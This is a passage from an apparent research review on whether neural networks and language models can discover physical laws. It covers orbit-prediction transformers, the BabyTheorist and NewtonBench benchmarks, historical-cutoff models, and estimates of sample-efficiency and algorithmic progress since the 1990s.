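In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) accept that the original transformer failed and trace the failure to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the model represented neighbouring bins as no more similar than distant ones, so it had to learn the layout of space from examples. It learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds in its internal map. Without an accurate measure of distance, the model could not represent a law that depends on it.

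In small experiments on a sine wave, the researchers measured how much data this layout costs:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52·V^1.33/D^1.15

V is the number of bins, D is the number of training tokens, and R² measures the quality of the map. By this formula, sixteen times as many bins require about 25 times as much data for an equally good map. A model that receives coordinates as ordinary numbers has the layout from the start. Its small errors build up over a long forecast, but Liu and colleagues found that adding noise to the training inputs largely solves this. With the added noise, these models forecast better than those that used bins.

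Even with this change, the model did not become Newtonian until the researchers limited how much of the past it could see. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's mechanics gives

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

Suppose a planet circles its star at distance 1, in units where its acceleration is also 1, and a model is given its position every 0.2 units of time. Two successive horizontal coordinates are 0.98 and 1. A straight line would take the planet to 1.02 next, but the acceleration pulls it back by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04, to 0.98. A model given only two positions must calculate this correction, which depends on the distance from the star, whereas a model given a hundred can fit an ellipse through them and continue the curve.

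| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The models that saw more of the past made better forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Choosing between these models by forecasting error would therefore have meant choosing one that followed Kepler's theory over one that followed Newton's.

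The experiment shows that a general-purpose network can represent the force law, but its Newtonian model is narrow. Every planet orbited the same star, so the model never had to learn how the force depends on the star's mass. With stars of unknown mass, the model would need three positions instead of two to infer how strongly the star pulls. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model based on forces should generalise better to situations unlike its training data, but they present this as speculation. They also chose the two-position limit because they knew the form of Newton's equations, so the limit is a prior they supplied.

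Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins but trained the model to predict positions and also estimate each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit. Its forecasts improved, even though it did not use the angular momentum estimates to make them. In another experiment, they gave a model that takes images as input the general form of the equations of motion and let it learn the forces. This reduced its average error in the angle of a swinging pendulum over twenty seconds from 0.88 to 0.22 radians.

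Christou and colleagues also warn that a model can get better at estimating a physical quantity, or the acceleration at one moment, without getting better at long forecasts. This supports the objection to linear readouts. Because they calculated their training targets from the known laws, their results show how to build physics into a model but don't show that a model can discover it.

### Explanations that transfer

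In orbit experiments, researchers look for one law they already know. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sets a more general task. A learner sees pairs of observations from before and after a change, without being told the cause. It has to discover a set of reusable operations and explain each pair as a short program made from them.

The main test is whether an explanation transfers. The learner infers a program from one pair of starting and final scenes, and the evaluators then apply it to a different starting scene. If an object moved one cell right and two cells up in the first pair, the program should move an object that starts elsewhere on the grid in the same way. A program that only stores the final picture reproduces the first pair but fails on the new scene.

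Baek and colleagues tested this on a ten-by-ten grid where hidden programs moved an object in one to three steps. In the hardest version, only a third of the possible programs appeared in training. Their model, NEO, builds a program one operation at a time and uses a single shared network to carry out every operation. The other two models in the table represent each change with a single code.

| Learner | Reproduces a familiar change | Transfers a familiar program | Transfers a new program | Transfers a longer program |
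|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code from a fixed list | 99% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| One continuous code, refined at test time | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NEO | 91% | 91% | 93% | 85% |

The continuous code gave almost perfect reconstructions but never transferred, so it must have stored the result rather than the change. The fixed list worked for programs seen in training but could not describe any others. NEO also identified basic moves that had appeared in training only as parts of longer programs.

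Favouring short programs was not enough for NEO to learn the right operations. When the researchers penalised long programs more heavily, transfer to new programs fell from 98% to 16% in one version of the model. The shortest way to explain a single change is to invent one operation for it, but a learner that does this every time needs a huge vocabulary, so a theory has to be compact across all the observations.

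In an arithmetic version, the hidden operations multiplied a number by 2, 3, 5 or 7. After NEO was trained on sequences of up to three multiplications, only 2% of its explanations for sequences of four to six transferred. Its score rose to 71% when it used more computation, sampling 1,024 programs and taking a majority vote. These worlds are small and free of noise, and Baek and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept.

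### BabyTheorist

*BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, 2026) turned this task into a much harder benchmark. Each observation is a pair of 15-by-15 grids showing objects before and after a hidden program has changed them. Each step of a program selects one or more objects and might rotate the topmost one, recolour every hollow one or move an object up by its own height. Some sequences of steps recur in many programs, so a learner can save effort by treating each sequence as a unit.

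ARC groups examples that share a rule, whereas BabyTheorist's training data are a stream of single pairs from many different programs, with no labels or groupings. The learner has to discover which operations exist. The benchmark has eight levels, and programs get longer at each level. On level 1, about 80% of programs have one or two steps, while on level 8 the most common length is nine steps.

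A learner takes a test before training on each level. If it gets at least 80% of the answers right, it skips the level's training data and moves on, which shows that what it learned earlier transfers to harder programs. Otherwise it trains on the level and retakes the test, and if it fails again, its run ends. Each test has 10,000 tasks. In each task, the learner sees two to five input-output pairs made by the same program and has to produce the program's output for a new grid. An answer counts only if every cell is correct.

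The benchmark has four modes. The simplest has one object and eight operations, so there are 512 possible three-step programs. The hardest has three objects, more ways of selecting them and up to fourteen operations, some of which first appear at later levels. This allows about ten million three-step programs. A learner's score is the sum of its percentages on the levels it attempts, up to a maximum of 800.

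| Learner | Simplest mode | Hardest mode |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on the stream | 7 | 9 |
| One code from a fixed list | 53 | 9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, not trained on the stream | 59 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, not trained on the stream | 58 | 52 |
| NEO | 137 | 23 |
| Learner given the true operations | 680 | 53 |

No system that had to discover the operations passed level 2. NEO went furthest, reaching level 2 in the two modes with one object but failing level 1 in the other two.

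The transformer failed most clearly. After brief training on the examples in each task, it reproduced them almost perfectly but got only 7% of the new grids right. Like the lookup table with the pendulum, it had memorised the examples without learning the rule behind them.

NEO, by contrast, often made the right change to the wrong object when the grid held two. In one task, both examples fitted two rules: "change the rightmost object" and "change the first object", counting from the top left. The rules gave different answers on the new grid, and NEO wrongly changed the rightmost object. It could have ruled out that choice from the training stream, because programs in that mode never select an object for being rightmost.

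GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 51% to 64% on level 1 across the four modes, although GPT-5.6 had scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. The lower score reflects missing experience as well as weak reasoning. The model had no tools and one attempt per task. More importantly, it had not seen the stream, so it didn't know this world's conventions. In more than half of its errors with a valid grid, the objects were correct but in the wrong places. For example, it moved one object three cells when the object should have moved up by its own height of two cells. The designers add examples until the benchmark's own selection rules agree on the answer, but a newcomer may consider rules that the benchmark never uses.

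Baek and colleagues gave one learner the list of true operations and a program that carries them out, then trained it by reinforcement learning to combine them. It cleared all eight levels in the simplest mode, five in the second mode and three in the third. Even before training, the search procedure alone got about 85% on level 1 with one object. So in the simple modes the hard part is discovering the operations. In the hardest mode this learner failed level 1, so choosing and combining operations is also hard when there are more objects and more ways of selecting them. The researchers adjusted the learner's settings using the public test, so its scores somewhat overstate its ability.

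BabyTheorist measures theory building better than it measures learning from few cases. Each level supplies 250,000 observations because smaller sets produced little progress in preliminary experiments. A learner that trained on every level would see two million. Skipping a level comes closer to measuring sample efficiency, since the learner then masters longer programs with no new training data.

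### Discovering altered laws

Language models' training data includes the law of gravity, so evaluators learn little by asking models to rediscover it. Evaluators can instead change the law. NewtonBench, which Zheng, Tam and colleagues introduced in October 2025, contains 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. According to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), each task hides a modified version of a known law, and the model must choose experiments to recover the equation. Some tasks embed the law in a larger system with other equations.

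If gravity fell off as 1/r^1.5 instead of 1/r², doubling the distance would cut the force to 35% of its value, whereas Newton's law predicts 25%. A single such comparison would refute the textbook answer, so a model that only reproduces that answer would fail the test.

A good experimenter needs remarkably few measurements here, provided it guesses the form of the law. If F = C·m₁^a·m₂^b·r^c, then taking logarithms gives

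log F = log C + a·log m₁ + b·log m₂ + c·log r

This equation has four unknowns, so four well-chosen, noise-free measurements determine the law, and a fifth can test it. If the true law has a different form, such as an added constant in the denominator, the fifth measurement will reveal a mismatch but won't show which form to try next. So few experiments are enough only with a prior about what physical laws look like, which a language model gets from its training data.

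Any score needs to include the number of experiments, because a success rate alone does not distinguish a model that needs five experiments from one that needs five hundred. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) uses NewtonBench with a fixed budget of queries, each of which returns the value of the hidden law for one choice of inputs.

Scoring also has to distinguish finding the law from fitting the data well. For NewtonBench, *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) reports both the error of the proposed law on 5,000 inputs and the share of proposals with the same mathematical form as the true law, whatever the values of their constants. A flexible curve could have a low error, but it would not match the law's form. A language model, Gemini 4 Argon, judges whether two formulas are equivalent, which adds some risk of misjudgment.

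Modified textbook laws still resemble the originals, so a model could get far on tests that use them by trying small variations on equations it knows. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) argues that such tests also give the model the relevant variables, and so leave out the conceptual part of discovery. It instead uses worlds with unusual force laws. The model releases test particles, observes their noisy paths and revises its hypothesis. Its proposed law must then predict the paths of new particles.

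*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) gives the model even less guidance. The model explores simulated rooms containing objects such as movable balls. In fourteen of the fifteen basic scenes, one physical law differs from normal. The other scene is a control with normal physics and a grey floor tile that has no effect. If a model also reports an altered law in the control, its reports from the other scenes are weaker evidence that it can discover laws.

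Case and Danger avoid the problem of recall by using a system that was not trained on any text. AlexNot-ODE, a version of their search program AlexNot, looks for the differential equations that best compress a few noisy measurements. It rediscovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business, though like AlexNot it relies on hand-written operations.

### Models that stop at a chosen year

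Another way to prevent recall is to train a language model only on text from before a discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a system on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Albert Einstein did in 1915.

A group at the University of Zurich trained Ranke-4B, a family of four-billion-parameter models, on historical text with cut-off dates that include 1913, mainly to study how people of the time thought. Michael Hla trained a small model on text from before 1900 and described famous experiments to it. The model sometimes produced statements that resembled later physics, such as that light comes in definite quantities of energy, but it was too small to reason reliably.

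Later knowledge leaks into such models easily. A scanned book may carry the date of its first edition but include an introduction written fifty years later. An early version of Talkie, a 2026 model with a cut-off at the end of 1930, contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933. Strict filters remove more of these errors but also discard genuine old text, which is already scarce. Developers can also introduce later knowledge by using a modern model to clean the text, write example conversations or grade answers. The person writing the prompt, who knows the answer, may mention exactly the experiments that turned out to matter.

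The cut-off year determines how much is left for the model to discover. By 1911, Einstein had published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and had used it to calculate that the Sun bends starlight, although his figure was half the value he reached in 1915. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's law predicts, and mathematicians had developed the geometry that the final theory needed. A model with a 1911 cut-off would therefore have to finish a theory that Einstein had already begun. Even a cut-off at the end of 1904, the year before Einstein published special relativity, would leave Hendrik Lorentz's equations for moving bodies in the training data.

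A model that rediscovered relativity would be impressive, but it would be one case, and the evaluators would know what to look for. With enough attempts, even a model that is mostly guessing may produce a sentence that sounds like relativity. It would be more convincing if the model produced equations and used them to calculate the part of Mercury's orbital precession that Newtonian gravity doesn't explain, and if the evaluators reported the total number of attempts.

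The history of astronomy also shows why a test should not rely on successes alone. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he had predicted. He later explained Mercury's motion by another unseen planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. A model that proposes an unseen planet for every anomaly would be right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury. A fair test would therefore measure whether the model can tell many real discoveries from ideas that were plausible at the time but turned out to be false.

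A failure would also prove little. Ranke-4B trained on about 80 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of what leading models use, so it might fail because it reads and calculates poorly, even if it is good at forming theories. A success would not show training-time sample efficiency either, because the model had already read billions of words.

If researchers train every learner from scratch on the same simulated orbits or the same BabyTheorist stream, a higher score cannot come from having seen more relevant data. It can for pre-trained language models, or when the training targets include the designers' knowledge of the law. Testing on altered laws can rule out recall of the original equation, but not practice on similar tasks, and the answers to a fixed set of tasks can leak once the tasks are public. A historical cut-off rules out recall only to the extent that the training text is free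 of later material. Extra computation could explain a higher score on any of these tests unless the evaluators limit it, and NEO's arithmetic score shows how large that effect can be.

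## Training data and sample efficiency since the 1990s

The tests with unfamiliar games and hidden laws are only a few years old, and nobody has run them on the systems of the 1990s. Researchers therefore have to use older evidence to judge whether machines now learn more from each observation than they did then. That evidence covers two quantities that can move in opposite directions: how much data leading systems trained on, and how much data systems needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

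### How much data leading systems used

| Year | System | What it learned | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | Yann LeCun's first digit network | Handwritten digits | 7,291 images |
| 1995 | TD-Gammon | Backgammon | 1.5 million games against itself |
| 1998 | LeNet-5, a later LeCun network | Handwritten digits | 60,000 images |
| 2001 | Banko and Brill's largest experiment | Choosing between easily confused words | 1 billion words |
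| 2012 | AlexNet | Labelling ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million images |
| 2015 | DQN | Atari games | 200 million frames per game |
| 2017 | AlphaGo Zero, longest run | Go | 29 million games against itself |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | Text | About 9 billion tokens |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | Text | 300 billion tokens |
| 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | Text | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| 2025 | Qwen3 | Text | 36 trillion tokens |
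| 2026 | DeepSeek-V4 | Text | More than 32 trillion tokens |

The rows do not form a single series because their units differ. A photograph comes with one label, a game of Go provides about 200 positions, and successive video frames are nearly identical. For text alone, the amount of training data grew less than tenfold between 2001 and 2019, then about 3,500-fold over the next seven years.

The companies behind the strongest models do not publish their training data totals, so the latest rows describe Chinese models that anyone can download. The figure for DeepSeek-V3 comes from the data company Kili Technology, and the figure for V4 comes from DeepSeek. Published totals can also be ambiguous. For example, Kimi K2.5 trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images (Raschka, 2026, *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*), but that total excludes the training data for Kimi K2, the earlier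 model it was built on.

Banko and Brill trained programs to use context to choose between words such as "then" and "than", and found that accuracy was still rising at a billion words of training text. They suggested that the field might gain more by collecting text than by refining its learning methods, and many developers later followed this suggestion.

### Counting the frames an agent needs

Reinforcement learning papers usually include a training curve, which plots an agent's score against the amount of play. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) used these curves to measure sample efficiency without running any experiments. He chose a target, such as DQN's median score on 57 Atari games, and read off each later curve the number of frames at which the agent first reached it. He defined sample efficiency as one divided by that number,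 then fitted an exponential trend to the best efficiency achieved by each publication date.

| Tasks | Time for sample efficiency to double |
|---|---|
| Atari games | 10–18 months |
| Controlling simulated bodies, given exact positions and speeds | 5–24 months |
| Controlling simulated bodies from images | 4–9 months |

If sample efficiency doubles every 11 months, a new agent three years later needs about a tenth as much play to reach the same score. The Atari estimates vary because they use four different agents' scores as targets. Matching DQN's score gave a doubling time of 11 months, while matching the score of C51, a stronger agent from 2017, gave 18 months.

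Progress was also uneven. Dorner found almost no progress on Atari in 2016, and the most efficient agent on the full set of 57 games dated from 2018. The trends cannot continue for long, because if progress on one walking task kept its pace, an agent would learn to walk from a single observation within six and a half years.

Some of the gain came from tuning rather than from a new learning principle. Rainbow became more than ten times as sample-efficient when other researchers retuned it, mainly by updating its network more often. They were aiming for efficiency, whereas earlier researchers had mostly aimed for a high final score. One version of the retuned agent used 32 times as much computation per frame.

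Reading numbers off other people's graphs introduces further errors. DQN's published curve stays below the final score its developers reported, so using the curve may make DQN look less efficient than it was and exaggerate the progress since then. Dorner's counts also cover only the final training run, which can leave out much of the training done during development. The developers of OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system, kept changing its network during the original training, and retraining it with the final design took less than a third as long.

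Later results suggest that the trend lasted a few more years. In 2021 EfficientZero passed DQN's median score on the 26 games of Atari 100k with one five-hundredth of the play, which implies that sample efficiency had doubled about every nine months since 2015. Those 26 games are easier for agents than the full set, so this rate is not strictly comparable with the earlier one.

### Image recognition with the same photographs

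For image recognition, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used a statistical model instead of individual curves. They collected the results of published ImageNet classifiers and fitted

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α₂·t + α₃·log(computation)

D = β₁ + β₂·t + β₃·log(images)

Here t is the number of years since 2012, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The coefficient α₂ measures the yearly improvement in how well methods used computation, and β₂ measures the yearly improvement in how well they used images. By this estimate, a given amount of computation became twice as effective every nine months. The estimated gain for images was 38% a year, but the uncertainty range ran from a loss of 47% to a gain of 134%, so the data are consistent with no gain.

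Classifiers still became more sample-efficient. Between AlexNet and the later ResNet-50, the error rate fell by 23.7 percentage points with no increase in training images. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute most of that drop to better use of computation, but a learner that makes fewer errors after the same images would also need fewer images to match the old error rate. In their formula, a higher C lets a smaller D produce the same accuracy.

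However, we cannot use the formula to estimate how many fewer images are needed. Solving it for a 2015 method that matches AlexNet's accuracy with the same amount of computation gives fewer than 30 images, which is absurd for a test with 1,000 categories. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the formula may fail far outside the range of their data, and most of the classifiers were trained on very similar numbers of images.

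A small experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gives a more direct comparison. In 2022 he rebuilt LeCun's 1989 digit network. He did not have the original images, so he imitated them by shrinking 7,291 randomly chosen digits from MNIST, a later collection. Adding modern techniques then cut the error rate by about 60% without more images or a larger network. At an exponent of 0.35, the steepest learning curve in the range reported for neural networks, that improvement is equivalent to training on about 14 times as many images. This is a modest gain in sample efficiency for 33 years of research.

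Karpathy also tried a miniature vision transformer, a newer design, with the same amount of computation as the old network, but it did badly. Some of what researchers have learned since 1989 evidently helps only with larger networks or more data.

### Language models and savings in computation

The best-known estimates of progress in language models measure computation, not data. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, covers 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. It finds that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of roughly five to fourteen months.

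Computation is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the parameters and tokens needed each halve every 16 months, the computation halves every eight months. It also halves every eight months if the tokens needed halve at that rate and the parameters stay the same. Ho and colleagues could estimate the total reduction in computation much better than the separate reductions in parameters and data. Their central figures imply that the data needed halved about every nine months, but the uncertainty range includes a slight increase. They also could not tell whether models had become better at using text or the text itself had improved.

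In a revised version of their study, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that training became 3,360 times more compute-efficient between 2012 and 2023, down from about 22,000 times in the earlier estimate. Replacing the LSTM with the transformer (a factor of 352) and adopting Chinchilla's balance of parameters and text (a factor of 3.7) together account for 88% of the revised figure on a logarithmic scale. The researchers extrapolated these figures from models with fewer than 30 million parameters and ran no experiments on datasets.

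Savings in computation can be misleading as evidence of sample efficiency, as Chinchilla shows. An influential rule from 2020 was to spend extra computation mostly on larger models. In their Chinchilla work, Hoffmann and colleagues instead recommended smaller models trained on more text. This change saves computation by using more data, so it improves compute efficiency but lowers sample efficiency.

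Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) discusses whether AI could rapidly speed up AI research. It describes past software progress as reaching the same abilities with less computation and less data, and infers that future progress would not require more data. This is a mistake, because the estimates it builds on establish only the saving in computation.

Gundlach and colleagues raise two more problems that apply to any such count. First, small gains do not simply multiply, since the improvements they tested would have given a 21.7-fold gain if each had kept its full effect, but together they gave a 7.9-fold gain. Second, the rate of progress depends on which model is the baseline. Efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year as training runs get larger when measured against the LSTM, but the same models have a constant twofold advantage over an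 ordinary transformer.

Better text explains much of the remaining progress. Patel and Han found a larger gain from datasets than from training recipes between 2019 and 2025. When they tested the two together, adding their separate effects accounted for most of the variation in benchmark scores, so new recipes did not depend on new datasets to work. The 2019 dataset consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 dataset drew on far more of the web, with a trained classifier selecting text likely to improve a model.

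Their experiment probably understates what better recipes contributed. Many changes to the transformer are meant to keep very large training runs from failing, so they don't help small ones. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb mediocre text. Their benchmark consists mostly of easy multiple-choice questions in English. Training on one dataset rich in scientific papers and code produced lower scores than training on the 2019 dataset, though it might have produced higher scores on a programming test.

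Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the wider evidence and offers a guess that the computation needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. At that tenfold rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Their designs are fairly similar, so better data probably account for a large share of the gain.

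Synthetic data can produce some of the largest reductions in training computation. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with about 3% of the training computation, not counting BERT's own training.

### What rising data use does and does not imply

Training sets have grown from thousands of images to trillions of tokens, but machines can get better at learning even as the data they use grows. This happened with Atari games. In the five years after DQN, the most play that any project used per game rose from 200 million frames to 90 billion, a factor of 450, as researchers pursued much higher scores. Over the same period, the amount of play needed to match DQN fell.

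Frames had also become faster to process and cheaper. DQN took 9.5 days to process its 200 million frames. MuZero processed 20 billion in 12 hours, and at that rate DQN's 200 million would take about seven minutes. For one simulated world, Dorner cites a price of 25 dollars per billion frames. At such prices, experimenters will often choose to give an agent a hundred times as much play rather than spend a month making it more efficient.

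The same is true of text. GPT-3 trained on 1.7 tokens per parameter, close to the ratio given by the 2020 rule. Under Chinchilla's rule, the same network would have received nearly twelve times as much text, with no change in its ability to learn. Developers now often use far more text, up to 2,000 tokens per parameter according to Kim and colleagues, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. Experiments by Kim and colleagues, and the Slowrun competition, show that models can also reach a given loss with several times less text if developers use more computation for training.

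Modern models also learn far more than older ones did, including facts that no learner could work out from a rule. A physicist can predict the period of an untested pendulum, but nobody can infer an unknown person's date of birth from other people's. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a large gap between the model's two sizes on tests of knowledge, although both trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, and attributes the gap to the larger model's ability to retain more facts. Even a perfect learner would need a great deal of text to learn all these facts.

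The table of training data shows that the leading systems reached their current abilities without becoming sample-efficient by human standards, but it cannot show that learning ability has stagnated. Developers might have built equally capable systems from far less data, but nobody has done so, and the savings achieved in experiments so far are too small to explain a gap of several thousandfold.

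A fall in the amount of data needed for a task is better evidence of improved learning, but it has weaknesses. Researchers who spend years on the same games can adapt an agent to them, as the tenfold gain from retuning Rainbow shows. A pre-trained model that masters an old task from fewer examples may be drawing on related material it has already seen. The measure also leaves out tasks that earlier systems could not do at all. Banko and Brill's programs could not have learned to write an essay from any amount of text, so the data they needed cannot be compared with what a later system needs.

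### Three explanations of the record

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel doubts that training-time sample efficiency has improved much in recent years. He thinks developers have mainly broadened and improved the data. Reinforcement learning fits this view because it in effect uses computation to make new training data. It generates many attempts, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to produce more like them.

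Patel's most original evidence is how quickly competitors catch up. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A rival can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but it cannot extract the developer's training methods that way. Patel argues that the gap should be wider if secret methods drove most of the progress. However, methods also spread through published papers and employees who change jobs, so we would expect a short gap either way.

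Beren Millidge takes a similar view of the past in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), but sees signs of change. He says that developers mostly enlarged models and datasets from 2022 to 2024. Since then, he writes, large laboratories have made bigger design changes, adopted a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters) and got reinforcement learning to work. He adds that reinforcement learning became practical partly because pre-trained models could already succeed at some tasks and earn a reward. It is therefore difficult to tell whether the gains come from the method or the earlier data.

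Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in a November 2025 interview that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and a person to a student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most of us would expect the second student to have the better career. He also pointed to models that do well on difficult tests but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, and then bring back the first when they fix the second.

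Sutskever doubts that evolution explains the difference. Evolution might have prepared people well for seeing and walking, but not for mathematics or programming, which are too recent. If people still learn those quickly and reliably, they must have a better way of learning in general. This is a serious argument, but evolution could also have supplied general abilities that people now reuse for mathematics.

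Much of Sutskever's evidence is anecdotal, and it predates the 2026 models. Since he spoke, ARC-AGI-3 has appeared, and models have gone from scoring under 1% on it to matching the median person's number of actions. This weakens the claim for new tasks that are small and have definite rules, but it does not affect the claim about how much data the models needed beforehand.

In September 2026, Forethought still expected AI to lag behind people in sample efficiency and generalisation. Models understand the transformer well, but they have read millions of explanations, tutorials and programs about it. Evaluators could test Forethought's argument by giving models and human specialists the only paper on a new technique and asking both groups to use the technique. If Forethought is right, the models should lose much of their usual advantage.

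Other researchers argue that scale and pre-training have themselves produced fast learning. This view goes back to GPT-3. Brown and colleagues gave it instructions with no examples, one example or up to about a hundred.

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing stray characters from inside a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Adding three-digit numbers | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
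| Adding five-digit numbers | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |
| Restoring words spelt backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The jump from 8.3% to 45.4% after one example is impressive because few web pages contain exercises in removing stray characters. However, the example may only have clarified the task. The addition results suggest that GPT-3 had not learned the general rule, since someone who knows how to carry can add five-digit numbers almost as reliably as three-digit ones. The model also received text as tokens instead of single letters and digits, which made all four tasks harder.

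Model size mattered as well as data. Brown and colleagues trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each, the largest model being about 1,400 times the size of the smallest. The larger models generally improved more when given examples in the input. The amount of pre-training text cannot explain that difference because it was the same for every model, but the larger models also used far more computation.

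On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 with 32 examples per task, while a large version of BERT fine-tuned on about 125,000 labelled examples scored 69.0. But GPT-3 had pre-trained on 300 billion tokens, roughly a hundred times as much text as the 3.3 billion words used for BERT. In this comparison, sample efficiency improved enormously at test time but not at training time.

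Patel and the defenders of scale can therefore both be right, since broader data can be the reason a trained model learns new tasks from a few examples. Sutskever's claim is harder to reconcile with theirs, because if he is right, models will fail to learn this way on tasks far enough from their training data. AutumnBench and BabyTheorist begin to test this, but neither has a historical series of results.

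### The comparison nobody has made

To measure the trend properly, researchers would need to train learning methods from each decade on the same broad set of new tasks, with equal data. They might compare a 1990s network and a nearest-neighbour method, the AlexNet and LSTM designs of the 2010s, and a current transformer with its best training recipe. The tasks should cover images, sequences, games and hidden physical laws, and the people who tune the methods should not see them. Each method would start untrained and learn from 100, 1,000, 10,000 and more examples, which would give a learning curve instead of a single score.

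The range of sizes matters because the curves may cross. A transformer could do worse than an older design at 1,000 examples, as Karpathy's miniature version did on digits, and much better at a million. The researchers should also give old methods modern tuning, since gains like those from retuning Rainbow would otherwise be mistaken for progress from newer methods. They would have to run the comparison twice, once with the computation available when each method was new and once with equal computation, because a method that learns more from the same data by training for longer is useful only to someone with enough computation to run it.

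Pre-trained models need a separate comparison, because testing them as they are measures how quickly they learn after training on trillions of tokens. To account for that earlier training, researchers would have to pre-train each decade's design on the same text before giving it the new tasks. Gundlach and colleagues came closest when they trained LSTMs and transformers on the same kind of text, but they plotted the results against computation and tested only how well the models predicted more text of that kind.

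Until someone runs these experiments, each part of the record leaves open some possible causes of a higher score. The table of data use does not rule out any of these causes. Dorner's agents started untrained, so more relevant earlier data cannot explain their scores, but tuning to familiar games or extra computation could. The ImageNet comparisons rule out additional data as a cause where the classifiers trained on the same photographs. The estimates for language models adjust for computation, but they cannot distinguish a better learner from better text, and they do not rule out contamination.
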